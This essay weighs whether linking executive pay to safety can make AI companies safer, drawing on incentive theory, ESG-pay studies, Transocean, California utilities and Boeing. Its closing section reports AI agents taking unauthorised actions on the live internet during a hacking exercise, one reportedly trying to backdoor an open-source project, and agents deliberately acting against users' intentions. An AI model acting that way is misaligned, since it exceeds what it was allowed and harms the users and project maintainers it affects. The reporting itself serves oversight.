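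The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions incentives. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

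Under Measure 8.3 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The measure lists seven signs of such a culture, including leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, staff feeling able to raise concerns, and the company not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities. Another is giving staff who assess and reduce risk incentives and enough independence "to discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking" and encourage unbiased assessments.

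The general promise in Measure 8.3 covers executives, because another part of the chapter asks companies to make senior managers responsible for the risks from their models. But the wording on incentives refers to staff involved in assessing and reducing risk, and does not mention bonuses, shares or executive pay. Paying risk assessors in cash would fit that wording well. A company could also follow it without changing its chief executive's pay, or could point to other signs of a healthy culture instead.

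METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template to help developers write policies that follow the code. The template, *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), includes a commitment to "creating incentives discouraging excessive risk-taking", especially for the people responsible for managing risk, who include senior executives. Each company decides what the incentives should be.

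## The case against tying pay to safety

Critics doubt that companies would become safer by designing their own safety incentives. They argue that a safety bonus draws effort towards whatever the company can measure, gives boards a new reason to raise pay, and may weaken an executive's sense of duty. It also cannot be used to punish anyone after the worst disasters, because there may be no money left to recover and no one alive to recover it.

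### Divided effort

An executive's time is limited, so a reward for one task can take effort away from another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built an influential economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* and illustrated it with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as encouraging curiosity.

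The model can also describe a chief executive with two tasks, releasing AI models quickly and making them safe. The executive's pay is:

Pay = fixed sum + (speed rate × measured speed) + (safety rate × measured safety)

Each measured result equals the executive's effort on that task plus a random error. Effort is a burden to the executive, and each extra unit adds more burden than the one before. The tasks are "perfect substitutes" if this burden depends only on total effort. An extra unit of effort on speed then makes the next unit on safety more burdensome too.

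Suppose an executive earns 10 for each unit of effort spent on speed and 2 for each unit spent on safety. Each unit moved from safety to speed earns the executive 8 more, so all the effort goes to speed. An executive with 10 units to give would earn 60 by dividing them equally and 100 by ignoring safety. Raising the safety rate to 9 would not change the choice. At 10, the executive would have no reason to prefer either task and might as well follow the board's wishes. At 11, all the effort would go to safety.

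The board could raise the safety rate to match the speed rate, but random errors in the safety measure make that expensive. An executive who dislikes risk will want extra pay to accept a bonus that depends partly on luck. In the model, this extra pay rises with the square of the rate, so raising the safety rate from 2 to 10 multiplies the extra pay by 25. Lowering the speed rate instead becomes more attractive as the safety measure gets noisier.

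Suppose a board can measure speed perfectly but cannot measure safety. A unit of effort is worth 10 to the company if it goes to speed and 12 if it goes to safety, and each unit spent on speed displaces half a unit of safety work. The best pay rate for speed is then 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4, well below the 10 that speed is worth. If the board also counted the harm to outsiders that safety work prevents, and so valued that work at 18, the best rate would fall to 1. A board that considers only shareholders will therefore reward speed too strongly from society's point of view, even if it applies this formula exactly.

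Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for tasks that are perfect substitutes. If a job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the person will do some work without a bonus, the best contract is a fixed salary with no performance pay. An AI company that applied this result would grant its leaders fewer shares and might not offer a safety bonus, but it could do nothing about the shares its founders already own.

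So far, the executive cares only about money and effort. A leader who cares about safety for its own sake would do some safety work unpaid. Suppose the leader values the first bit of safety work at 12 per unit, and this value falls by 2 with every unit done. Suppose also that the cost of one more unit of effort equals the total effort so far. The leader would then choose as follows:

| Speed rate | Safety rate | Effort on speed | Effort on safety |
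|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

A small safety bonus now raises safety work from 1 unit to 2. Cutting the speed rate to 6 doubles safety work again but nearly ends work on speed. Raising the safety rate to 6 instead produces just as much safety work and preserves far more work on speed. Supporters of safety-linked pay can fairly reply that a safety bonus is the better tool wherever a board can measure safety well. But if the measure covers only part of safety, the higher rate will also draw effort away from the other parts.

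Bonuses can favor speed even if no formula mentions it. As Haggerty observes, many companies probably expect the benefits of AI to show up in the revenue and profit measures they already use. Those measures don't count the disasters a company avoids.

Instead of paying a safety bonus, boards can also restrict what executives may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers often rely on rules when they cannot easily measure performance. An AI company could forbid the release of any model that has not passed certain tests. In their model, employers also do better by giving hard-to-measure tasks to one person, with weak incentives, and easily measured tasks to another, with strong incentives. This supports the proposal to pay risk assessors in cash. But they caution that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. Somebody at an AI company still has to weigh speed against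 safety before each release.

### Targets that outsiders cannot check

Bebchuk, who argued that share-based pay gave bankers too much reason to gamble, is sceptical of bonuses for social goals. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2023) studied the 2020 pay of chief executives at 97 US companies in the S&P 100 index. Just over half tied part of that pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures. Only about a quarter of those companies disclosed how much of the pay depended on the measures, and it was usually between 1.5% and 3% of the total.

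The pay measures covered a small part of what people affected by the companies care about. Many companies rewarded executives for employee diversity or fewer injuries, but none rewarded them for higher wages or better job security. Adding more measures might not help, because boards would add the ones they could count and executives would neglect the rest. Executives can also meet a target without achieving its purpose. For example, a company can cut its carbon emissions by selling a polluting plant to a private buyer and continuing to buy what the plant makes. An AI company could likewise reduce its incident count by licensing a risky model to another firm to release.

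A defender could reply that a few measures might cover more of AI safety than of the welfare of everyone a company affects, because safety is a much narrower goal. But a company can still do well on one part of safety and badly on another, as Microsoft could under its security measure.

Bebchuk and Tallarita are more concerned that outsiders can rarely check whether a bonus was deserved. Such checks matter because chief executives often have influence over the directors who set their pay. Outsiders need a clear and objective goal, the actual result, and enough context to tell whether the goal was difficult. Only one company, the electricity supplier Exelon, provided all three. It explained how it calculated the length and frequency of power cuts, published three years of targets and results, and disclosed that its 2020 targets matched the top quarter of the industry.

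Dow, a chemicals company, disclosed more than most. It set a target of 28.4% for the representation of women worldwide and reported 28.1%, but it did not give the figure at the start of the year, so readers cannot tell how hard the target was. Meeting it would have required an increase of 0.4 percentage points from a starting figure of 28%, but 3.4 points from 25%.

When outsiders cannot judge a target, boards can use it to pay executives more. Suppose a chief executive has a target bonus of $1.5 million. If the board shifts 10% of that bonus from other targets to safety, the executive gains only if the safety target is easier to meet than the ones it replaced. If the board instead adds a $150,000 safety bonus and scores safety performance at 140% of target, the executive receives another $210,000 whether or not safety has improved.

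Some pay consultants, who earn fees for designing such plans, reject this criticism. According to the Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans*, Ira Kay of the consultancy Pay Governance argues that executives consider other groups' interests because investors press them to and because the company's survival depends on it. Kay and two colleagues also found that executives were somewhat less successful at meeting ESG goals than financial ones, so adding ESG goals could reduce a bonus if its maximum stays the same. Bebchuk and Tallarita answer that such goals can make a higher maximum look acceptable.

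Two studies of data from before 2014 also count against Bebchuk and Tallarita's theory that weak boards adopt ESG measures to please the chief executive. Both found that companies with more independent boards were more likely to use the measures. Bebchuk and Tallarita suggest that executives who worry about shareholders' opinions may use them as camouflage. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since adoption by either a weak board or a strong one would then fit it. Their findings on disclosure are much stronger evidence.

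They also warn that ESG bonuses may weaken executives' incentives to serve shareholders. For AI safety, that could be an advantage, because a weaker reward for speed can increase work on safety. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, similarly suggests that even if ESG measures are imprecise, weakening the financial incentives alongside them may direct executives towards real progress. The article reports that pay became less sensitive to financial performance, with no corresponding change in short-term profits or stock returns.

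### Whether payment crowds out conscience

A leader who would have delayed a dangerous release out of conscience might treat the delay as just another business trade-off once a bonus depends on safety. Researchers call this loss of other motives "crowding out".

Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price*, observed a similar effect at day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. When the researchers introduced a fine, significantly more parents came late, and the number did not fall after they removed the fine. Parents may have come to see lateness as something they could buy.

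In the experiments in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999), people cooperated less under weak sanctions than under none, and the sanctions prompted them to see the decision as a business one instead of an ethical one. *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2022) later showed that whether people see a decision as business or ethical affects how readily they misrepresent facts. The researchers could strengthen or weaken this effect by changing how people thought about the decision, including how much concern they had for others.

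These results are a stronger argument against small safety bonuses than against large ones. A chief executive who knows that a failed safety score costs $150,000 may conclude that the board values safety at that amount.

The best recent evidence against crowding out comes from vaccination. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, followed 5,019 people in a randomised Swedish trial that had offered 1,131 of them about $24 for a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. The offer raised uptake by 4 percentage points. If it had crowded out their sense of duty, fewer of them should have taken the later doses, for which nobody offered money, but the researchers found no such drop. They also found no harm to blood donation, trust in vaccine providers or people's sense of moral obligation, and could rule out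 even small negative effects on all 21 outcomes.

A later study, *Incentives to Vaccinate* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2024), found that a guaranteed $20 raised uptake by 13 percentage points in the short run, again without reducing later vaccination. Schneider notes in a University of Zurich article that the Swedish payment was moderate and that very high incentives might have different effects. Research on other kinds of payment is less clear. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) describes earlier evidence on paying land users to protect nature as mixed.

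Money may also help less than supporters of safety-linked pay expect. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* describes a review of economics experiments. The reviewers found that financial incentives had a negligible average effect on performance after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. They suggested that paying people to get Covid-19 shots might work less well than many assumed, yet the vaccination trials found clear gains. Perhaps it is easier to buy a single act, such as getting vaccinated, than better work over a whole year. If so, a pay penalty for one forbidden release would be more promising than pay based on a general safety score.

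Much safety work depends on quality, and a person's own motivation seems to matter more for quality than incentives do. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a review of 40 years of research, found that incentives better predict how much people do, while their own motivation better predicts how well they do it. It also concluded that the two do not necessarily conflict.

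The experiments on fines and vaccination involved small sums and ordinary people, so they are weak evidence about chief executives. If money does crowd out conscience, the shares that AI leaders hold, which already give them a financial reason to avoid delay, are a bigger worry than a safety bonus would be.

### Penalties nobody can collect

In the earlier example of a $100 billion company, a leader would have to expect to forfeit more than $800 million after a catastrophe. That figure assumes someone will certainly collect the money. If the chance of collecting it is one in two, the threatened forfeiture must exceed $1.6 billion. If the catastrophe would destroy the company, the courts and the leader's wealth, no threatened forfeiture is large enough.

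Weil (2024) describes the same limit on lawsuits in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. After such a disaster, a court's award would bankrupt the company, or no working legal system would be left to enforce it. Trout (2024) calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem", meaning that hardly anyone could be made to pay for the harm.

A leader who expected to die in a catastrophe would already have a stronger reason to prevent it than any bonus could give them. An overconfident leader would feel that reason less, and would also be harder to deter.

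Pay can therefore address these dangers only by responding to earlier warning signs. Weil's proposal for the courts shows how this might work. He imagines an AI system that uses deception and coercion to recruit people for a clinical trial, in which 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so the court awards that amount in punitive damages, which gives each participant $20 million on top of the $100,000.

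A board could apply similar reasoning to pay. To make a leader bear 1% of the expected cost, the board would take back $20 million after the near miss. If only one in four such decisions led to a visible failure, it would have to take back $80 million.

Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the actual harm. A contract has the advantage of avoiding these limits, because a board and an executive can agree on its terms in advance. But someone would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, and a board friendly with its chief executive has reason to choose a low figure.

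Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that such penalties would not work for dangers that are likely to come without warning. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that they could give companies strong incentives to eliminate the warnings without doing much about the danger. A company might train its model not to deceive people in clinical trials but leave it just as likely to deceive them elsewhere. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. A board that copied his approach would need the same restriction, and would also have to penalise executives who hid near misses.

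Other proposals would charge companies instead of their leaders. Trout wants governments to run a compulsory scheme that covers AI developers against such disasters and charges them fees based on risks estimated by experts, including the developers. The fees would reduce profits before any disaster, so they would affect leaders who own shares even without a safety bonus. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for alone. This would increase the money available to victims, although a large enough catastrophe could exhaust it too.

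Of the pay designs, a penalty for the release itself best avoids the collection problem, because the board can impose it while the company still exists.

### Where the two sides agree and differ

Bebchuk and Tallarita agree with supporters that executives, left to themselves, have too little reason to protect people outside the company. They do not rule out a better kind of bonus, but it would need objective, comprehensive measures that outsiders could check, standardised so that executives could not pick the flattering ones. They think boards would adopt it only under strong pressure from shareholders. Supporters who want companies to publish their safety targets want some of the same things, and neither side has much reason to defend a vague target worth 1% of a leader's pay.

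Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. If safety bonuses have reduced actual accidents, and not just reported ones, in industries that have long used them, the critics' fears about distorted effort are probably exaggerated. For AI, much depends on whether executives could improve a safety score without making the models safer, and whether dangerous systems usually fail in small ways first. It also matters whether boards would tie enough money to a demanding safety target to rival the incentive from executives' shares, and whether shareholders could make them do so.

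## Whether safety-linked pay has made other industries safer

US companies that tie executives' pay to a numerical safety target through a fixed formula tend to have fewer workplace injuries, but researchers have not shown that the pay causes the difference. Companies whose directors decide at their own discretion how much to reward executives for safety do not tend to have fewer injuries. In the best-known case, the drilling company Transocean paid safety bonuses for 2010, the year in which an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people.

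### Workplace injuries

Workplace injuries are a good test of safety-linked pay because they happen often and companies count them in a similar way. The usual US measure is the incident rate, the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year. Larger workplaces, and smaller ones in hazardous industries, report their figures to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency.

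In *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*, Michaely, Schmid and Wang (2024) studied the pay disclosures of most listed US companies from 2006 to 2021. They call a goal "explicit" if it has a numerical target and a fixed formula turns the result into pay. Astec Industries, for example, based 15% of its annual cash bonus on having fewer than 1.26 injuries per 100 full-time workers. They call a goal "implicit" if it has no numerical target or if directors decide how much the result affects pay. In 2021, Apple's directors could raise or lower executives' bonuses by up to 10% for the company's ESG record. Only 37% of the safety goals in the sample were explicit.

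The researchers then compared each company's incident rate in years with and without a safety goal, using injury data that begin in 2016. They found almost no difference for all safety goals together. When they separated explicit from implicit goals, the rate was about 0.52 lower in years with an explicit goal than in years with none. The average rate was 2.1, so a company with 10,000 workers and an average rate would have about 52 fewer injuries a year out of 214. The rate was no lower in years with an implicit goal.

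The size of the difference is very uncertain. Within the margin of error, the same company could have anywhere from 2 to 105 fewer injuries a year with an explicit goal than with an implicit one. Fewer than 5% of the observations in the full sample had usable injury data, and those came mainly from large or dangerous workplaces.

Comparing a company with itself over time removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as its industry, but not the effect of things that change together. A board alarmed by a run of accidents might add a safety formula to executives' pay, hire more safety staff and replace old machinery in the same year. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whatever the board does. Michaely and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause, and they knew of no natural experiment that would let them.

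*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a study presented at an accounting conference in 2022, also found fewer injuries at companies that tied executives' pay to workplace safety. It found more injuries at companies where bonuses were more sensitive to performance, but both results are again only associations.

The same study complicates the argument that shares make executives careless. Injuries were less common where executives' wealth depended more on the share price, perhaps because injuries cost the company money. But they were more common where executives' wealth depended more on how much the share price moved, as it does with options. An option's owner gains if the price rises a lot, but if it falls a lot, they can lose no more than the option is worth.

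The study's evidence about boards is somewhat stronger. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US corporate reform law, some companies moved to boards with a majority of independent directors. Injuries rose at those companies, and their boards became less likely to tie pay to workplace safety. This is in tension with the earlier finding that companies with more independent boards were more likely to adopt ESG measures. Independent directors may like broad social goals but know less about what makes a factory dangerous, or care more about short-term earnings.

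### Weaker incentives to take risks

The research that comes closest to showing cause is about ordinary pay. In the mid-2000s, a new US accounting rule made companies count stock options as an expense, and they granted fewer. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* reports that companies then committed fewer and less severe workplace violations. The rule had no obvious way to affect safety except through pay, so the options may have contributed to the violations. That inference would fail if something else made workplaces safer in the same years, especially at companies that had relied heavily on options.

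The study also measured how much a chief executive gained from swings in the share price. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure, a typical gap between companies, was associated with 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties for the average company.

Pressure to meet financial targets also seems to affect safety. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes research by Caskey and Ozel, who matched OSHA injury records from 2002 to 2011 with companies' accounts. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company was under the most pressure to meet earnings expectations. In *Production and Externalities*, Chen and Wittry (2025) model how such harm could arise. In their model, when monitoring managers becomes more expensive, a company relies more on performance pay, and its managers then make production decisions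 that do more harm to society.

These results fit the theory of divided effort, in which a weaker reward for speed can lead to more safety work. They suggest that an AI company might reduce risk by granting its leaders fewer stock options, even if it never finds a good way to measure safety.

### Environmental and social goals

Researchers have studied ESG-linked pay in general much more than safety-linked pay. The early results were favourable. In *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) studied S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013 and concluded that adding social and environmental criteria to executives' pay led companies to focus more on the long term, become more valuable and perform better on social and environmental matters.

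Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2022), in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, studied 4,395 companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. Companies that tied executives' pay to ESG measures also improved on important ESG outcomes, but not on financial performance. Adoption was associated with pressure and voting by institutional investors, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies may adopt ESG pay to satisfy some of their shareholders. Those shareholders could also have pushed for better results directly, which makes it harder to tell whether the pay caused the improvement.

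Michaely and colleagues found that ratings of companies' environmental and social performance rose gradually after companies first adopted such pay, with no clear upward trend beforehand. This makes it less likely that companies added the goals once they were improving. Across the whole period, only companies with explicit schemes had better ratings when they used such pay than when they didn't.

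However, ratings are a poor substitute for counts of real harm, and even the counts can be misleading. Companies with explicit emissions goals had lower direct emissions relative to their revenue, by about 41% of the sample average. But Michaely and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Li, which found that companies with climate-linked pay were more likely to outsource their emissions. Outsourcing would reduce a company's direct emissions even if total emissions stayed the same.

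Other researchers have looked at how hard the goals are to meet. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, examined the proxy statements that S&P 500 companies published in 2023. Of these companies, 315 tied some pay to ESG goals, nearly all through the annual bonus. The results below come from companies that disclosed how their executives did:

| Result | ESG goals | Financial goals |
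|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded every goal | 76% | 44% |
| Missed every goal | 2% | 22% |

Badawi and Bartlett think it more likely that executives did better on ESG goals because boards set the goals at levels they could reach than because they worked harder. If harder work were the reason, companies that met all their goals should have improved their ESG ratings, but Badawi and Bartlett found no significant link on any of the three ratings they used.

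Goals that depended on directors' judgement were easier to meet than fixed ones. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, for instance, earned part of his bonus for the year to June 2022 by carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees". Michaely and colleagues found a similar gap in 2021. Among companies that disclosed their results, 85% of those with implicit schemes met every goal, compared with 62% of those with explicit schemes. Only companies whose goals were both implicit and hard to measure paid their chief executives more than companies with no such goals. That supports the critics' fear that boards use vague goals to raise pay, but also suggests that a board can avoid the problem by using a formula.

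European evidence on vague goals is no more encouraging. In *All Hat and No Cattle?*, Efing, Ehmann and colleagues followed European executives from 2013 to 2020. By the end of that period, about 60% of them had some pay linked to ESG goals. Most of the measures left room for discretion, had very small weights and hardly affected how much pay could vary. These weak measures were common at financial firms and large companies, particularly for their most visible executives, which the researchers think is consistent with greenwashing. Their article on a Columbia Law School blog, *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024), adds that overall pay varied less for executives whose pay depended more on ESG goals. These executives have less to lose from a bad year than those with purely financial goals.

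Gantchev (2024) concludes in *Beyond ESG* that pay measures of every kind have little effect on what executives receive, and that companies use them mainly to get shareholders to agree on pay and strategy. A measure that barely changes an executive's pay is unlikely to change a dangerous decision. Michaely and colleagues estimate that chief executives received an average of $407,000 from environmental and social goals in 2021, or 4.3% of total pay, among the 277 companies for which they could calculate it. That is more than the security part of Nadella's pay but small compared with most executives' shares.

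### Fewer accidents or fewer reports

Companies report their own injury figures, so a safety bonus can reward them for leaving injuries out. A federal jury in Tennessee convicted a former safety manager at Stone & Webster Construction on eight counts of fraud for falsifying injury records at three nuclear power plants. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, he did it to collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses, which depended partly on injury rates.

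Fraud on that scale may be rare, but milder forms could be common. A worker may keep quiet about a sprained wrist if colleagues would lose a bonus, or a manager may decide that an injury needed only first aid. *Workplace Safety and Health*, a 2012 report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that safety incentive programmes may affect whether workers report injuries. It found that three-quarters of US manufacturers had such programmes or other safety policies that might have a similar effect. These programmes mostly reward ordinary workers, but an executive whose bonus depends on the injury rate has a reason to introduce them.

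The best evidence in favour of safety-linked pay has a serious weakness. Companies with explicit safety goals report fewer injuries, but they also have the strongest financial reason to report a low number. Michaely and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gap comes from safer work. A study of deaths would help because they are much harder to hide, but a single company usually has too few for a reliable comparison.

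### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that was drilling a well for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people, nine of whom worked for Transocean.

Safety made up 25% of the company's executive bonus that year, two and a half times the weight that Microsoft later gave security. Half of the safety score depended on the company's rate of recorded injuries. The other half used a "potential severity" rate, intended to reflect how serious incidents could have been. Lower numbers are better on both:

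| Measure | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Potential severity rate | 34.0 | 41.5 | 35.4 |
| Transocean employees killed | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Transocean told shareholders that 2010 was its safest year ever by these measures. The table only partly supports this, because the potential severity rate was lower in 2008.

Barr (2011) objected in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, published in Fortune, that the statistics ignored the deaths. According to the company's definition, the injury rate did include employees' deaths, but it counted each one as a single incident, the same as an injury that needed stitches. If a company's staff work 40 million hours a year, an injury rate of 0.74 means 148 incidents. Nine deaths would add only 0.045 to the rate, and nine fewer minor injuries would cancel out that increase.

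Transocean narrowly missed its 2010 target of 0.73. Its result of 0.74 earned about 97% of the target payment for that half of the safety score, on the company's published scale. The formula had a number, an industry definition and three years of published results, and it still gave executives almost the full score on injuries in the year of the disaster.

In the end, Transocean's executives received only two-thirds of their safety bonus, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*. Their total bonus came to 44.8% of target. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) puts chief executive Steve Newman's total bonus at $374,062 and his pay package at $5.8 million. About $139,000 of the bonus must have been for safety, or 2.4% of the package. In February 2011, the directors raised his salary by $200,000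 a year, which was more than he would have lost if they had paid him no safety bonus. After heavy criticism, the executives said they would donate their safety bonuses.

The directors had been stricter for 2009, when four employees died and the bonus plan paid nothing, than they were for 2010, when nine died. In correspondence published by Transocean (2011), SEC staff asked why the committee had withheld bonuses because of deaths in 2008 and 2009 but awarded them for 2010. In its revised disclosure, the company stressed how much time executives had spent responding to the disaster and said that their efforts had preserved its "financial flexibility". The committee was free to decide each year how much deaths should affect bonuses.

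Losing the 2009 bonus did not prevent the explosion, which came less than four months into 2010. A single case cannot show whether a stricter rule would have made a difference. But the measure was clearly a poor choice, because most recorded injuries on a rig come from everyday hazards such as slips, falls and heavy equipment. A rig can have few such injuries and still be badly prepared for a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from the well.

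### California's electric utilities

California has gone further than most governments in pushing companies towards safety-linked pay. Its legislature passed AB 1054 in 2019, a year after power lines owned by the utility PG&E started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The law lets large electric utilities apply each year for a safety certificate. To get one, a utility must base every executive officer's incentive pay on measurable, enforceable safety and financial metrics. New executive contracts must also put a significant part of pay into long-term awards that executives hold, or the company defers, for at least three years.

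If a certified utility's equipment starts a fire, regulators presume that the company acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. The law also limits how much the company must repay to a state fund that covers wildfire claims. These protections give a utility a financial reason to adopt safety-linked pay even if its directors see no merit in it.

The law lets utilities decide whether to tie all incentive pay to safety and whether to cancel it after a deadly wildfire. PG&E chose to combine safety with other measures. Boardroom Alpha, which analyses company filings, reports that PG&E defended its 2025 pay programme by pointing to its measures of safety, customer outcomes and financial stability, its clawbacks, and its commitments under AB 1054.

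The fire record since 2019 shows no clear success. State investigators blamed PG&E's lines for the 2020 Zogg Fire, which killed four people, and the 2021 Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. Southern California Edison held a safety certificate when the Eaton Fire killed 19 people in January 2025. The federal government has sued the company, alleging that its equipment started the fire.

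These fires do not prove that the pay rules failed, since there might have been more fires without the rules. It would be equally hard to credit the rules for a long run without deadly fires, because California's utilities have also cut power during high winds, cleared trees, buried lines and installed equipment that shuts off power faster when something touches a line. The law covers all the state's large private utilities, so California has no similar group to compare them with, and the weather changes the fire danger from year to year.

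The California Public Utilities Commission requires the utilities to report safety figures each year in a form that others can inspect, as PG&E did in its *2025 Safety Performance Metrics Report* (2026). Investors can use these reports to check whether a bonus score matches what the company told its regulator.

### Boeing and the banks

Boeing changed its bonuses after a panel blew off one of its 737 MAX 9 aircraft in flight in January 2024. Investigators found that the factory had left out four bolts. In its commercial aircraft unit, Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% of the annual bonus score, which had previously been based 75% on financial results. This is one of the largest shifts from financial goals to safety at any major company, and it covered ordinary employees as well as executives.

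Boeing's factories show signs of improvement. After the accident, the US aviation regulator limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month, and in October 2025 it allowed an increase to 42. But the regulator had also tightened its inspections, and Boeing had appointed a new chief executive and slowed production to fix defects. Any of these could explain the improvement. The production limit alone removed much of the reason to rush that a bonus would otherwise have had to outweigh.

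The bank pay rules that followed the 2008 crisis are even harder to judge. From 2014, the European Union limited bankers' bonuses to the size of their fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval. Britain dropped the limit in 2023 but kept rules that make banks defer part of senior bankers' bonuses and let them reclaim bonuses years later.

Banks could offset the EU limit on bonuses by raising salaries, and many did. A bank can defer a bonus or claw it back, but it cannot easily recover a salary. The limit therefore reduced the reward for a successful gamble, but it also reduced the amount a banker could lose after a failed one.

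Deferral and clawback avoid this problem, but their effect on risk is hard to isolate because regulators also made banks hold more capital in the same years, which would have made failures less likely whatever bankers earned. The evidence on stock options is more useful because the accounting rule changed pay without directly changing how companies had to manage risk. It supports the idea that how executives' pay is structured affects how much harm their companies do, but it does not show that a threat to take money back would work as well.

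### What separates the better cases from the worse

Safety-linked pay looks most promising where harm is frequent. In the example with 10,000 workers, the number of injuries would vary by about 15 a year through luck alone, so a fall of 52 would stand out. Disasters are too rare for improvement to show up so clearly. If a company cut its yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, its chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from 82% to 90%. Its record would probably be perfect either way, so a board that paid for results usually couldn't tell good management from luck.

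AI systems often fail in small ways, such as giving an answer they were trained to refuse, and a company could count these failures. There is no such record for the disasters that worry supporters of safety-linked pay. Transocean's injury rate was falling before the blowout, which suggests caution about using small failures to judge the risk of disasters.

Having an outside body measure safety also helps, although employers keep their own injury records. OSHA sets common definitions for those records and can inspect workplaces. Even this would be an advance for AI, which has no equivalent of an injury rate that every developer must calculate in the same way, so a developer's directors can choose both the safety measure and the target executives must meet.

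The cases also support a penalty that good results elsewhere cannot offset. In Australia, large investors expect companies to cut executives' pay after deaths that were within the executives' control, according to Guerdon Associates' *Are executive pay outcomes sufficiently impacted by fatalities?* (2025). Transocean's directors imposed such a penalty in 2009, but nothing bound them to do so again. A rule written into executives' contracts would be harder to relax after a disaster, when directors may sympathise with colleagues working hard to contain it. AI companies could adopt such a rule without a reliable safety score if they defined in advance which harms or decisions would trigger it.

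## Whether a safety bonus at an AI company could be measured and large enough

Most measures of AI safety that a board could use today depend on information the company controls. Outside evaluators could reduce executives' control over the score, but companies still choose the evaluators and limit what they examine. For founders, making the bonus large enough to matter is an even bigger obstacle than measuring safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic holds so many shares that a change of about half a cent in the share price is worth as much to him as a year's salary.

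### What a board could measure

| Measure | What it captures | Who controls it | How executives could raise the score without improving safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Harm and near misses that someone noticed | The company, unless a victim notices first | Monitor less, count several incidents as one, or stay silent |
| Dangerous-capability tests | What a model could help someone do | Mostly the company | Test weakly, so that the model looks less capable |
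| Misbehaviour tests | What a model does in staged situations | Whoever writes the scenarios | Choose easy scenarios, or train the model to do well on them |
| Compliance with the company's safety framework | Whether the company kept its own rules | The company, which writes the rules | Loosen the rules |
| Spending or staff | Effort | The company | Relabel other work as safety work |
| An outside assessor's judgement | The quality of the company's tests and safeguards | The assessor, within limits the company sets | Pick a lenient assessor or narrow the assignment |

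Incident counts are AI's closest equivalent to the injury counts used in other industries, but there is no agreed definition of an incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had internet access. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took most of them. AISI warned readers not to treat each action as a separate breach. A bonus formula could reasonably count 19 incidents, 10, or fewer.

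Companies that monitor their AI agents more closely also find more incidents. In May 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR their most capable internal models and much private information. A company that monitored its agents poorly would have had fewer incidents to contribute.

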